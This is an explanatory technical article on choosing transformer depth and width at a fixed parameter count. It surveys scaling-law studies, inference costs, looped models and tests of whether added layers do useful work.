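The most detailed sweep of shapes is *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, which covers 152 configurations and 254 training runs at twelve budgets from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The models predict web text one byte at a time. Parameter counts within each budget agree to within about half a per cent because the feed-forward width was adjusted after the depth and main width were chosen.

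The study asks whether good shapes have something in common in how their outputs respond to their inputs. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input number. The study averages over examples and takes the overall size of the result:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right], \qquad F = \sqrt{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}^2}$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is large when inputs $i$ and $j$ change the outputs strongly and in the same direction. For example, if a network has two inputs and one output, $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the entries of $G$ are 9, 12, 12 and 16, and $F$ is 25. If the network instead has two outputs, $3x_1$ and $4x_2$, the two entries of 12 become zero and $F$ falls to 18.4, although each input has as strong an effect as before. $F$ therefore rises with both the strength of the responses and their overlap ("gradient superposition" in the study).

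Text consists of separate symbols, so the study represents each byte by 256 numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. It then calculates how the outputs would change if these numbers could vary continuously. It also rescales the outputs to a standard size before measuring $F$. The table shows some of the networks with 30 million parameters.

| Layers | Width | Test loss, nats per byte | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
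| 1 | 1,600 | 1.295 | 7,300 |
| 2 | 1,160 | 1.132 | 1,760 |
| 4 | 812 | 1.076 | 590 |
| 8 | 536 | 1.048 | 360 |
| 16 | 380 | 1.036 | 68 |
| 32 | 268 | 1.031 | 70 |
| 64 | 204 | 1.035 | 79 |

The 32-layer network is four times as deep and half as wide as the 8-layer one, the same ratios as in the running pair. Its loss is 0.017 nats per byte lower, or 1.6 per cent. Very shallow networks are clearly worse, but between 16 and 64 layers the loss varies by less than half a per cent.

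The relation between $F$ and the loss depends on the budget. The correlations below are taken across the shapes within each budget. The best depth is the one with the lowest validation loss.

| Parameters | Best depth tested | Correlation of $F$ with test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 6 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 5 | −0.19 |
| 1.6 million | 5 | −0.06 |
| 5 million | 8 | 0.61 |
| 10 million | 20 | 0.95 |
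| 20 million | 24 | 0.95 |
| 30 million | 32 | 0.96 |
| 50 million | 40 | 0.97 |

The correlation is at least 0.95 at every budget from 10 million parameters upward, but it disappears at 1 and 1.6 million. The single-layer network at 1 million had the lowest $F$ of the twelve shapes but the second-highest test loss.

The correlations are high largely because the shallowest networks have both a very high $F$ and a very high loss. Without the one- and two-layer networks at 30 million parameters, the correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.63. Among the eight networks with at least 12 layers, it is about −0.36. $F$ is therefore useful for ruling out shapes that are much too shallow, but it does not help to choose between the plausible ones.

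### Why a low F need not cause a low loss

The study uses a simpler model, linear regression on noisy data, to explain the association. If the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, fitting the noise along that direction takes a large coefficient. That coefficient makes predictions on new data worse and the output more sensitive to the input, so error and $F$ rise together. In a simulation with 128 inputs, both were about 20 with 128 training examples. With 512 examples, the error was 0.03 and $F$ was 1.03.

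Without noise, the relation can reverse. If there are also fewer examples than inputs, a larger $F$ means that the model has recovered more of the true pattern, so the error falls as $F$ rises. A low $F$ is useful only if the network also responds to the parts of the input that matter. For example, a model that ignores its input has an $F$ of zero but is a poor language model.

No one has shown that noise plays the same role in the language models. Changing the shape alters what the network can compute, how it trains and how sensitive it is, and any of these could affect the loss. The study proposes a causal test, which it did not perform, that would reduce the sensitivity to harmful variations while keeping the architecture fixed, and then measure the loss. For the best shape at each budget, parameter count alone also explains more of the variation in validation loss than $F$ does (98.8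 per cent compared with 93.7 per cent).

### Deriving a rule for how depth should grow

A designer who has found a good shape at one size needs a rule for larger sizes. One derivation, in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), starts from a loss with one term for width and one for depth:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{a}{n} + \frac{b}{L}$$

Here $E$ does not depend on shape. Superposition may explain the width term. A network can represent more features than its width has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and the interference between them falls roughly as $1/n$. The depth term would follow if most layers performed similar computations.

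For a fixed parameter count $N = 12Ln^2$, one can replace $L$ by $N/(12n^2)$. The part of the loss that depends on shape becomes

$$\frac{a}{n} + \frac{12\,b\,n^2}{N}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives $n^3 = aN/(24b)$. The best width therefore grows as $N^{1/3}$, and since $L = N/(12n^2)$, the best depth does too. Their ratio, $n/L = a/(2b)$, is the same at every size. According to *Neural Scaling Universality*, the GPT-3 and Pythia models have ratios close to the predicted one. Their designers may not have chosen the best shape, so this agreement doesn't establish that the predicted ratio is optimal.

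The minimum is hard to locate because, by the same formula, the loss changes little near it. At the best shape, the width term is twice the depth term. If the 36-layer network had that shape, the shape-dependent part of the loss would be only 14 per cent higher for an 18-layer network of equal size and 11 per cent higher for a 72-layer one. The total loss would rise by a smaller percentage. For the 9-layer network, the width term would halve and the depth term would quadruple, raising the shape-dependent part by 67 per cent.

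The rule changes if the two terms fall at different rates. For a depth term proportional to $L^{-\alpha}$ and a width term proportional to $n^{-\beta}$,

$$L \propto N^{\beta/(2\alpha+\beta)}$$

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* fitted a loss of this type to its 152 configurations and found $\alpha \approx 0.27$ and $\beta \approx 0.49$. These values make the best depth grow as $N^{0.48}$. A separate fit, which lets the best depth shift with the budget, gave

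$$L \approx 5.3\left(\frac{N}{10^6}\right)^{0.46}$$

where $N$ includes the embeddings. The two fits agree well because they use the same models and training recipe, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Five rules from 1 to 8 billion parameters

The table applies each rule to the 36-layer network of about one billion parameters and increases its size eightfold.

| Source of the rule | How the best depth grows | Layers at 8 billion | Width at 8 billion |
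|---|---|---|---|
| *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* | $N^{0.46}$ | 94 | 2,680 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | $N^{1/3}$ | 72 | 3,060 |
| Levine and colleagues | With the logarithm of width | 52 | 3,620 |
| Fahim and Karim | About $N^{0.15}$ | 49 | 3,700 |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | Hardly at all | 36 | 4,330 |

Without the adjustment to start from 36 layers, Levine and colleagues' threshold rises from 40 layers to 56. In Fahim and Karim's rule, depth grows with training compute $C$ as $C^{0.12}$ and width as $C^{0.34}$. The parameter count $N$ then grows as $C^{0.80}$, so depth grows as $N^{0.12/0.80} = N^{0.15}$. This rule has the weakest support, because its derivation does not determine how to divide parameters between depth and width. The particle-physics study found that the best ratio of width to depth grows as $\sqrt{N}$, exactly as it would if the network were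 widened without adding layers.

Part of the problem is that the formula with the exponent 0.46 extrapolates from models with at most 50 million parameters. It gives 126 layers at one billion parameters and 328 at eight billion. In Fahim and Karim's untuned runs at one billion parameters, 80 layers did worse than 24.

Tuning could explain some of the disagreement between the rules. The particle-physics study tuned the learning rate and batch size for each shape and found almost no growth in depth. The byte-level study used a base rate of 0.0003 for every shape and found the fastest growth. If that rate was too low for its small models, the deep networks may have benefited from their larger effective steps. However, the two studies also used different data and architectures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tuning.

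The best shape may depend on the data, even with perfect tuning. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses models that fit a linear relation from examples in their input. For these models, the best depth grows with width $n$ as $n^\nu$, where $\nu$ describes how quickly the variation in the data falls from its strongest directions to its weaker ones. In terms of parameter count $N$, the best depth grows as $N^{\nu/(2+\nu)}$. The exponent is 1/3 when $\nu = 1$ and 0.46 when $\nu = 1.7$. On this account, studies that use different data can correctly find different best shapes.

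The rules also predict different things. Levine and colleagues' theory predicts where depth stops having a special advantage in what attention can represent, while the other rules aim for the lowest loss after training. The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a little noise or poor tuning can shift the apparent best depth by a factor of two, about as much as the rules in the table differ.

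### Making some layers wider than others

All these rules assume that every layer has the same width. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) varied the width across layers while keeping the depth and parameter count fixed. At 500 million parameters, networks that were narrowest in the middle did better than networks that widened throughout, narrowed throughout, or were widest in the middle.

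In the standard version of the variable-width model, the narrowest layer is three quarters of the way through the network and has 30 per cent of the original width. The first and last layers are wider than in the constant-width model. A narrow layer reads and changes only part of the running sum. The rest bypasses it, and later layers can use it again.

| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, narrow middle | Change in average width |
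|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 | −10.0% |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 | −11.0% |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 | −10.5% |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 | −10.9% |

The average width falls because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width. Layers of width 1 and 7 have as many weights as two layers of width 5, since $1 + 49 = 25 + 25$, but their average width is 4 instead of 5. The smaller average reduces the computation for attention, so training took about 3 per cent fewer operations. Wu and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the new design could match the two-billion-parameter baseline with 22 per cent fewer operations.

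The improvements of 0.022 to 0.039 nats are as large as many of the differences between deep and wide networks. The theoretical argument for equal widths concerns random fluctuations in plain networks, so it provides little evidence about transformers.

Varying the width between layers is difficult in practice because each width needs its own efficient code for the hardware, and unequal layers are harder to divide among processors. With current software, using fewer operations may therefore not reduce the running time.

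### What depth costs when the model runs

A transformer that generates text stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. This store, the KV cache, saves it from recomputing them at each step. In standard attention it contains $2Ln$ numbers per token, and for a fixed parameter count

$$Ln = \sqrt{\frac{NL}{12}}$$

so quadrupling the depth doubles the cache. For a text of 32,768 tokens, at two bytes per number, the 36-layer network needs 7.2 gigabytes and the 9-layer network needs 3.6. The weights in the layers take only about 2 gigabytes in either network. Many models reduce the cache by letting several attention heads share keys and values, but if both shapes do this to the same extent, the deep one still needs twice as much.

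Depth also slows generation, because the layers run in sequence. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the 42-layer network with 9.0 million parameters took 11 minutes to solve 128 problems with 1,000 cities each. The 6-layer network took 4.2 minutes, although it had more than twice as many parameters.

The best depth depends on how long the user will wait for each answer, because a faster network can use the time it saves to search through more candidates. Luo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 problems with 100 cities by letting each network keep several partial routes at once. Within about 12 minutes, a 24-layer network had the smallest gap, 0.0044 per cent, compared with 0.0056 per cent for the 42-layer network and 0.0138 per cent for a 6-layer network with a width of 512. When they allowed more than two hours, the 42-layer network did best.

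### A procedure for choosing

1. **Work out which depths are affordable.** Set limits on memory and response time before comparing losses. At one billion parameters, a limit of 5 gigabytes for the KV cache on texts of 32,768 tokens rules out anything deeper than 17 layers, unless heads share keys and values.
2. **Choose a few shapes across a wide range.** For one billion weights in the layers, good candidates are 12, 18, 24, 36 and 48 layers, with widths of about 2,650, 2,160, 1,870, 1,530 and 1,320. After rounding the widths to suit the hardware, adjust the feed-forward stage to restore the parameter count.
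3. **Test the candidates at two smaller sizes.** Halving the width at each depth gives models of about 250 million parameters, and halving it again gives about 63 million. A single small size can mislead, since the best depth rose from 6 to 40 layers in the byte-level study as the budget grew. If the best depth rises between the two test sizes, the full-sized model may need more layers as well.
4. **Tune each shape.** Run a short learning-rate sweep for each one, with three seeds at the best setting. Keep the residual design, data and number of training tokens per parameter as close as possible to those planned for the final model.
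5. **Convert the difference in loss into a cost.** By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a loss 1 per cent lower is worth about 14 per cent more parameters. If a deeper model gains 1 per cent but generates text 40 per cent more slowly, a slightly larger, shallower model may be better when there is memory to spare.
6. **Compare the two best shapes on the intended tasks.** Petty and colleagues found benefits of depth that the loss did not fully reflect. If the scores differ by less than they do between seeds, choose the shallower model, because it is faster and needs less memory.

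If these tests aren't feasible, 24 to 36 layers is a reasonable choice for a standard transformer with one billion parameters. The 24-layer network had the lowest loss in Fahim and Karim's experiments at this size, the 36-layer network of Li and colleagues clearly beat a 9-layer one, and Levine and colleagues' threshold is about 40 layers. A 9-layer network makes sense mainly when fast responses or long texts matter more than lowering the loss by a few per cent.

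## Testing whether the added layers do useful work

A 36-layer transformer can have a lower loss than a 9-layer one with the same number of weights even if its extra layers compute nothing new. They might repeat the same kind of correction and only reduce its error. That would be an inefficient use of depth because layers run one after another, which is a reason to examine what the layers of a trained network do.

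### Three ways to use a layer

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, consider three possibilities for what a network's layers do. The first is composition, in which each layer builds new features from those below it, so early layers might handle grammar and later ones meaning. The second is a smooth path, in which the network moves its vector gradually from input to prediction, and more layers let it follow the path more closely in smaller steps. The third is averaging, in which every layer attempts the same overall correction and makes its own error, and the errors partly cancel in the running sum.

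The loss should fall faster with depth if the layers follow a smooth path than if they average. Suppose each of $L$ layers contributes $1/L$ of the total change. If the layers average, each makes an error proportional to $1/L$. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is about $\sqrt L \times 1/L = 1/\sqrt L$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as $1/L$. If the layers follow a smooth path, each takes a straight step that deviates from the curve by only about $1/L^2$. Adding these errors the same way gives a total of $\sqrt L \times 1/L^2 = L^{-3/2}$, so this part of the loss falls as $1/L^3$.

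Going from 9 to 36 layers therefore divides this part of the loss by 4 if the layers are averaging and by 64 if they follow a smooth path. There is no similar general law for composition, because its benefit depends on the structure of the data.

| Sign | Composition | Smooth path | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers in a deeper network | Do the same work as in a shallower one | Take smaller steps | Take smaller steps |
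| Simple inputs | Stop changing early | Change throughout | Change throughout |
| Updates from neighbouring layers | No fixed pattern | Point in similar directions | Nearly unrelated |
| Depth-dependent loss after full training | Depends on the data | About $1/L^3$ | About $1/L$ |

### Update angles and the inverse depth law

Liu and colleagues looked for these signs in Pythia, a family of open language models. For about two million tokens of web text, they computed the angle between the vector that enters a layer and the vector that leaves it. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90 degrees, and the layers in between turned it by roughly 26 degrees each. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The vectors for the remaining 0.4 per cent stopped changing early, but the tokens the researchers checked in this group were the first tokens of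 documents, not simple words that needed less processing.

Across the Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly as $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, and updates from neighbouring layers had little correlation. Smaller angles in deeper models are consistent with either averaging or a smooth path, but the weak correlation is evidence against the latter. Pythia models of different depths also differ in width and parameter count, so depth may not be the only cause of the smaller angles.

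The loss provides a separate test. Liu and colleagues fitted

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{c_n}{n^{\alpha_n}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

to 203 training runs from the Chinchilla study, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. They had left out the 40 runs with the highest losses. The width exponent was $0.98 \pm 0.08$ and the depth exponent $1.2 \pm 0.3$, with an average error in the predicted loss of 0.4 per cent. When they counted only the layers between the first and the last, the depth exponent became $1.1 \pm 0.2$. Exponents near 1 for both dimensions lead to the rule that depth and width should grow in proportion.

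The fit clearly excludes an exponent of 3, but the value of 1 is less certain. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as width to the power 0.67, so the data contain few networks that are deep and narrow or shallow and wide. A fit to such data can predict the loss accurately and still misjudge how much depth and width each contribute. The two estimates of uncertainty also disagree. The original was 0.3, but refitting on random resamples of the runs gave a depth exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, which varied depth and width separately, found a depth exponent of about 0.27, although its models were small and shared one base learning rate.

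### What a known teacher reveals

To see what each kind of depth use looks like, Liu and colleagues trained residual networks with 6 to 48 layers, the students, to imitate a 128-layer network with random weights, the teacher. All of the networks had a width of 32. When every layer of the teacher had the same weights, the vector followed a smooth path. When each layer had its own random weights, the vector moved more like a random walk, which no sequence of smooth steps can follow.

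With the random-walk teacher, the students' loss fell roughly as $1/L$. Their updates were even across layers and nearly at right angles to those of neighbouring layers, as in the language models. With the smooth teacher, the exponent on $1/L$ started near 1 and rose to 3 during training. It stayed near 1 when the teacher's outputs were sharply peaked, because the students learned slowly and had not finished training.

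A language model's targets are often sharply peaked too, so an exponent of 1 could also come from a smooth path that the model has not finished learning. The nearly unrelated updates are therefore stronger evidence for averaging than the exponent is.

Liu and colleagues accept that a weaker form of composition may remain, in which groups of layers do different jobs, with averaging within each group. In their example, Pythia-12b has to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They disrupted the vectors for the landmark's name and restored one vector at a time. An earlier group of layers retrieved information about the landmark, and a later group used it to produce the city. If a task needs only a few such groups, a 9-layer network may already have all of them, and the extra layers in a 36-layer network would mainly make each group larger.

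### Why attention might lead to averaging

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why layers would behave alike. Standard attention uses a nonlinear function, the softmax, to turn comparisons between tokens into weights, and the softmax can put almost all the weight on one token. Linear attention uses the raw comparisons and can't ignore irrelevant tokens completely. In linear models, such as those in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, the benefit of depth depends on how the data's variation is spread across directions.

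Peng and colleagues gave both types of model a list of labeled inputs and a new input to label. The easy task was to find the matching input and copy its label. One layer of softmax attention solved this completely, while linear attention needed many layers and learned the strong directions in the data before the weak ones. The difficult task was to average the labels of the two most similar inputs. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss above a fixed floor fell roughly as $1/L$, whatever the spread of the data.

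The formula behind this result is exact for their model, whose output is the average of $L$ predictions, one from each layer. If $A$ is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and $C$ is the average product of the errors of two different layers, then

$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

For example, with $A = 1$ and $C = 0.2$, the loss is 0.29 with 9 layers and 0.22 with 36. Adding layers removes the errors that differ between layers, but not the error they all share.

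However, the design of the main softmax model forces it to average. Every layer reads the same unchanged context, so no layer can build on another's processing of that context. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of inverse depth scaling when they relaxed these restrictions, but only on the same kind of artificial task. The experiment gives a plausible mechanism for averaging in language models but doesn't establish that they use it.

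### The curse of depth

The position of the normalisation may also limit what late layers contribute. Most current language models are pre-normalised, meaning that they normalise the input to each layer but let the running sum grow, so each late layer changes the sum only slightly. If the starting vector and all the contributions are unrelated and equally long, the last layer changes the sum's direction by about 18 degrees in the 9-layer network and 9 degrees in the 36-layer one. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a late layer would have to produce a much longer vector to change the sum substantially.

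*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the weak contribution of late layers the "curse of depth". The slope of a pre-normalised layer's output with respect to its input is 1 plus a term proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the running sum. As the variance grows, the slope approaches 1 and the layer passes its input on almost unchanged.

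Their theorem allows the variance to grow at any rate from linear to exponential. With exponential growth, even infinitely many late layers would have only a limited effect. But in the recurrence behind the theorem, each layer multiplies the variance by about $1 + 1/\sigma$, so the variance grows roughly as $L^2/4$ with depth $L$. Starting from 1, it would be about 330 after 36 layers. The theory therefore predicts that late layers make small changes, not that they become useless.

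Experiments support the idea that normalisation affects which layers are useful. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from several pre-normalised models, including Qwen3 and Llama 2, and tested them on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually made little difference. In BERT-Large, which normalises after adding each layer's contribution, the late layers mattered most and the early ones could be removed with little effect. Two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation showed the same contrast.

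As a remedy, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalised input to layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt\ell$. This slows the growth of the sum and adds no weights. The table shows perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Standard pre-normalisation | With the scaling | Difference in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.037 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.35 | 0.074 |
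| 350 million | 19.58 | 18.20 | 0.073 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 | 0.080 |

With the new scaling, a model with 7 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.50 nats after 20 billion tokens, compared with 2.69 without it. The gains are large compared with most differences between model shapes, but every method used the same learning rate at a given size, which may have suited the scaled version better. An older method, which only reduces the starting size of some weights, achieved about 70 per cent of the gain at 130 million parameters and 60 per cent at 250 million. In a separate test at one billion parameters, the new scaling beat a method of this kind by 0.11 nats.

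Later work questions whether the $1/\sqrt\ell$ scaling makes late layers useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it concentrates computation in earlier layers instead. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tuned the learning rate for every method at every depth up to 512 layers, and found that models with the scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256. Since ordinary pre-normalised networks can gain from far more than 36 layers, the curse of depth doesn't explain why a 36-layer network would fail to benefit from its depth.

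*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also reports higher variance and poorer use of layers in deeper models. Its experiments kept width fixed, so the deeper models had more parameters.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model composes results across layers, it should use its later layers more on problems with more steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time by passing its input straight to the next layer, and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed.

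Skipping a layer in the first half of the network substantially changed the computation in later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, but still affected the predicted word. Skipping a second-half layer only for the earlier tokens in a text had almost no effect on how the network processed later tokens. The second half therefore seems mostly to refine the prediction for the current word and to produce few intermediate results that later steps reuse.

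They then summarised where the important layers lie with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$. If three layers have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is $10/6 \approx 1.7$. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. But they used only 20 examples for each level, and a question's official difficulty may not match the number of steps that the model needs.

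To compare models of different depth, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors in Qwen 2.5 14B from those in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model appears to spread similar computations over more layers. But the two models also differ greatly in width and parameter count, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. A linear map can also predict most of a vector accurately while missing a small new feature that matters for a difficult answer.

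The finding does not hold for all transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was clearer when they trained the model to predict only the answer, not the question. This suggests that ordinary language-model training, as well as the architecture, helps determine how a network uses its layers.

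### Reusing layers instead of adding weights

Looped models, which pass the signal through the same layers several times, provide the strongest evidence that depth can provide more than averaging. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared each looped model with two ordinary models, one with the same number of weights and one with the same amount of computation.

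Some tasks need many steps of computation but few weights. On adding 32 three-digit numbers, a one-layer transformer scored 0 per cent, the same layer applied 12 times scored 99.6 per cent, and a network with 12 separate layers scored 100 per cent. On artificial school mathematics problems, one layer scored 24.5 per cent, while one layer applied eight times and eight separate layers both scored 73.2 per cent.

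Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The ordinary 24-layer model had one billion parameters, and the smaller models had the same width. "Reasoning primitives" are simple exercises such as following a chain of variable assignments.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers applied | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
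| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| Looped twice | 12 | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 10.12 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Looped six times | 4 | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

Looping closed only a third to a half of the perplexity gap to the 24-layer model and helped little with recalling facts, because storing facts takes weights. On reasoning primitives, even the four-layer looped model beat the 24-layer one. A looped model has as many weights as the same model without looping but uses two or six times the computation. The extra computation may explain much of its lead over the unlooped model, but it can't explain the lead over the 24-layer model, which uses just as much computation.

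Another of their experiments kept parameters, depth and computation equal. They trained the 24-layer model with a penalty that made successive blocks of four layers almost identical. Its score on maths word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 per cent and on reasoning primitives from 47.5 to 57.2, while perplexity hardly changed. But a weaker penalty lowered the score on reasoning primitives to 42.5, so the benefit depends on the penalty's strength.

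Given these results, similarity between layers is weaker evidence that they are averaging. A looped model uses the same layers on every pass, yet it solves problems that a single pass can't. Layers with similar weights can carry out successive steps of a calculation if each step uses the result of the one before.

Later studies mostly confirm the difference between loss and reasoning. In *CHASE* (2026), looped models had lower perplexity than ordinary ones with the same number of weights, but higher perplexity than 24-layer models that used the same amount of computation. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) looped four layers three times and scored 71.2 on BLiMP, a grammar test, compared with 70.5 for 12 separate layers. On another task, with a different training mix, all looped versions scored between 13.1 and 17.5, while the ordinary model scored 38.7.

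Letting the number of passes vary from token to token may work better. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a comparison by Bae and colleagues at equal forward computation. An ordinary model with 315 million parameters reached a loss of 2.782, and a model with 167 million that applied its layers twice reached 2.808. A third model, also with 167 million, chose the number of passes for each token and reached 2.751. It used less computation per token, so it could train on 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. When it also trained on 20 billion, its loss was 2.775, still slightly below the ordinary model's.

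Differences in compute remain the main difficulty in judging such claims. According to *SMELT* (2026), most studies compare looped models with ordinary ones of equal parameter count, so the reported gains include the effect of extra computation. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, the looped model uses about four times as much training computation per token as its baseline with equal parameters, so the study adds a larger baseline. Looping a model only after its initial training is less promising. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) cites a study in which models with a fixed number of loops did worse than ordinary models at equal computation, while an adaptive number helped.

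Very deep networks have also succeeded in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In 2025, Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that agents learning to reach goals in simulated environments improved with networks of up to about 1,000 layers. They did not narrow the networks as they added layers, so the deepest ones had far more parameters. This is good evidence that extreme depth can be trainable and useful, but it doesn't separate the benefit of depth from that of parameter count.

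### Widening and deepening the same model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, started from one 12-layer language model and changed its width and depth separately, with the same data, number of tokens and optimiser settings. They wanted to know whether added attention heads do new work or duplicate existing work. Their measure, functional substitutability, switches off one head and rescales another in the same layer to make up for the loss:

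$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{change in the output after the repair}}{\text{change in the output without the repair}}$$

If switching off a head changes the output by 0.10 and the best rescaling of another head reduces the change to 0.08, $S$ is 0.2. The table gives the average $S$ when the best substitute is chosen from all the other heads in the layer and when it is chosen from only two of them.

| Model | Parameters | Best of all heads | Best of two heads |
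|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, width 768 | 124 million | 0.213 | 0.124 |
| 12 layers, width 1,152 | 250 million | 0.252 | 0.133 |
| 18 layers, width 768 | 167 million | 0.215 | 0.133 |

Both larger models had a lower validation loss than the original. Deepening reduced the loss more per added parameter than widening did, and it hardly changed the best available substitute. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that more of the capacity added by deepening did independent work.

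The head counts in the table explain much of the difference more simply. The wider model has 18 heads per layer and the other two have 12, so each of its heads has more possible substitutes. When every head has two candidate substitutes, the wide and deep models score the same. The parameter counts are also far from equal, since widening added 126 million weights and deepening added 43 million. Returns diminish with size, so the smaller addition would gain more per added weight even if shape had no effect, about a quarter more by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the test as evidence that depth is generally preferable.

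The measure is still a reason to be cautious about importance scores, because a component can have a clear effect on the output and still be replaceable. In a vision transformer, a standard estimate of each head's importance had a correlation of only 0.24 with how well the head could substitute for another.

### Tests to run on a trained pair

One test is to **skip each layer in turn**, passing its input straight to the next layer, and record the rise in loss. It also helps to measure how much the contributions of later layers change, as Csordás and colleagues did, because a large change means that those layers depend on the skipped one. The rise in loss doesn't show how well a network trained without that layer would do. It may be too high because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs, or too low because other layers compensate. The test texts should include mathematics problems, which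 earlier studies found the most sensitive to such changes in the network.

**Swapping two layers** can help show whether they average or build on each other. If neighbouring layers average, their order should hardly matter, while a layer that builds on the one before it should fail when it comes first. A small effect could also mean that the layers follow a smooth path, because neighbours on such a path do nearly the same thing. Swapping layers that are far apart helps separate these two explanations, since their updates should differ more on a smooth path. Even then, swapping two identical layers in a looped model would have no effect, although they could still be carrying out two successive steps.

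**Update angles.** This test measures the angle between the vectors before and after each layer, and the angle between the updates made by successive layers. Under both averaging and a smooth path, the typical before-and-after angle in the middle of the 36-layer network should be about a quarter of that in the 9-layer one. Successive updates should be nearly at right angles if the layers average, but point in similar directions if they follow a smooth path. The measured cosines should be compared with the background value of about 0.03 for unrelated random vectors of 1,530 numbers. The first tokens of documents should be counted separately. A layer with a small angle may still matter, because a small change in the vector can decide the answer.

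None of these tests can show that the deeper network solves problems that the shallower one can't. To test that, the experimenter can train a 36-layer and a 9-layer transformer of equal parameter count on problems with a known number of steps, such as adding 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers. Each network needs its own tuned learning rate and several seeds. If the two do equally well on short problems and only the deep network succeeds on long ones, its extra layers are doing sequential work. A third network that applies the 9 layers four times would show whether that work needs separate weights.
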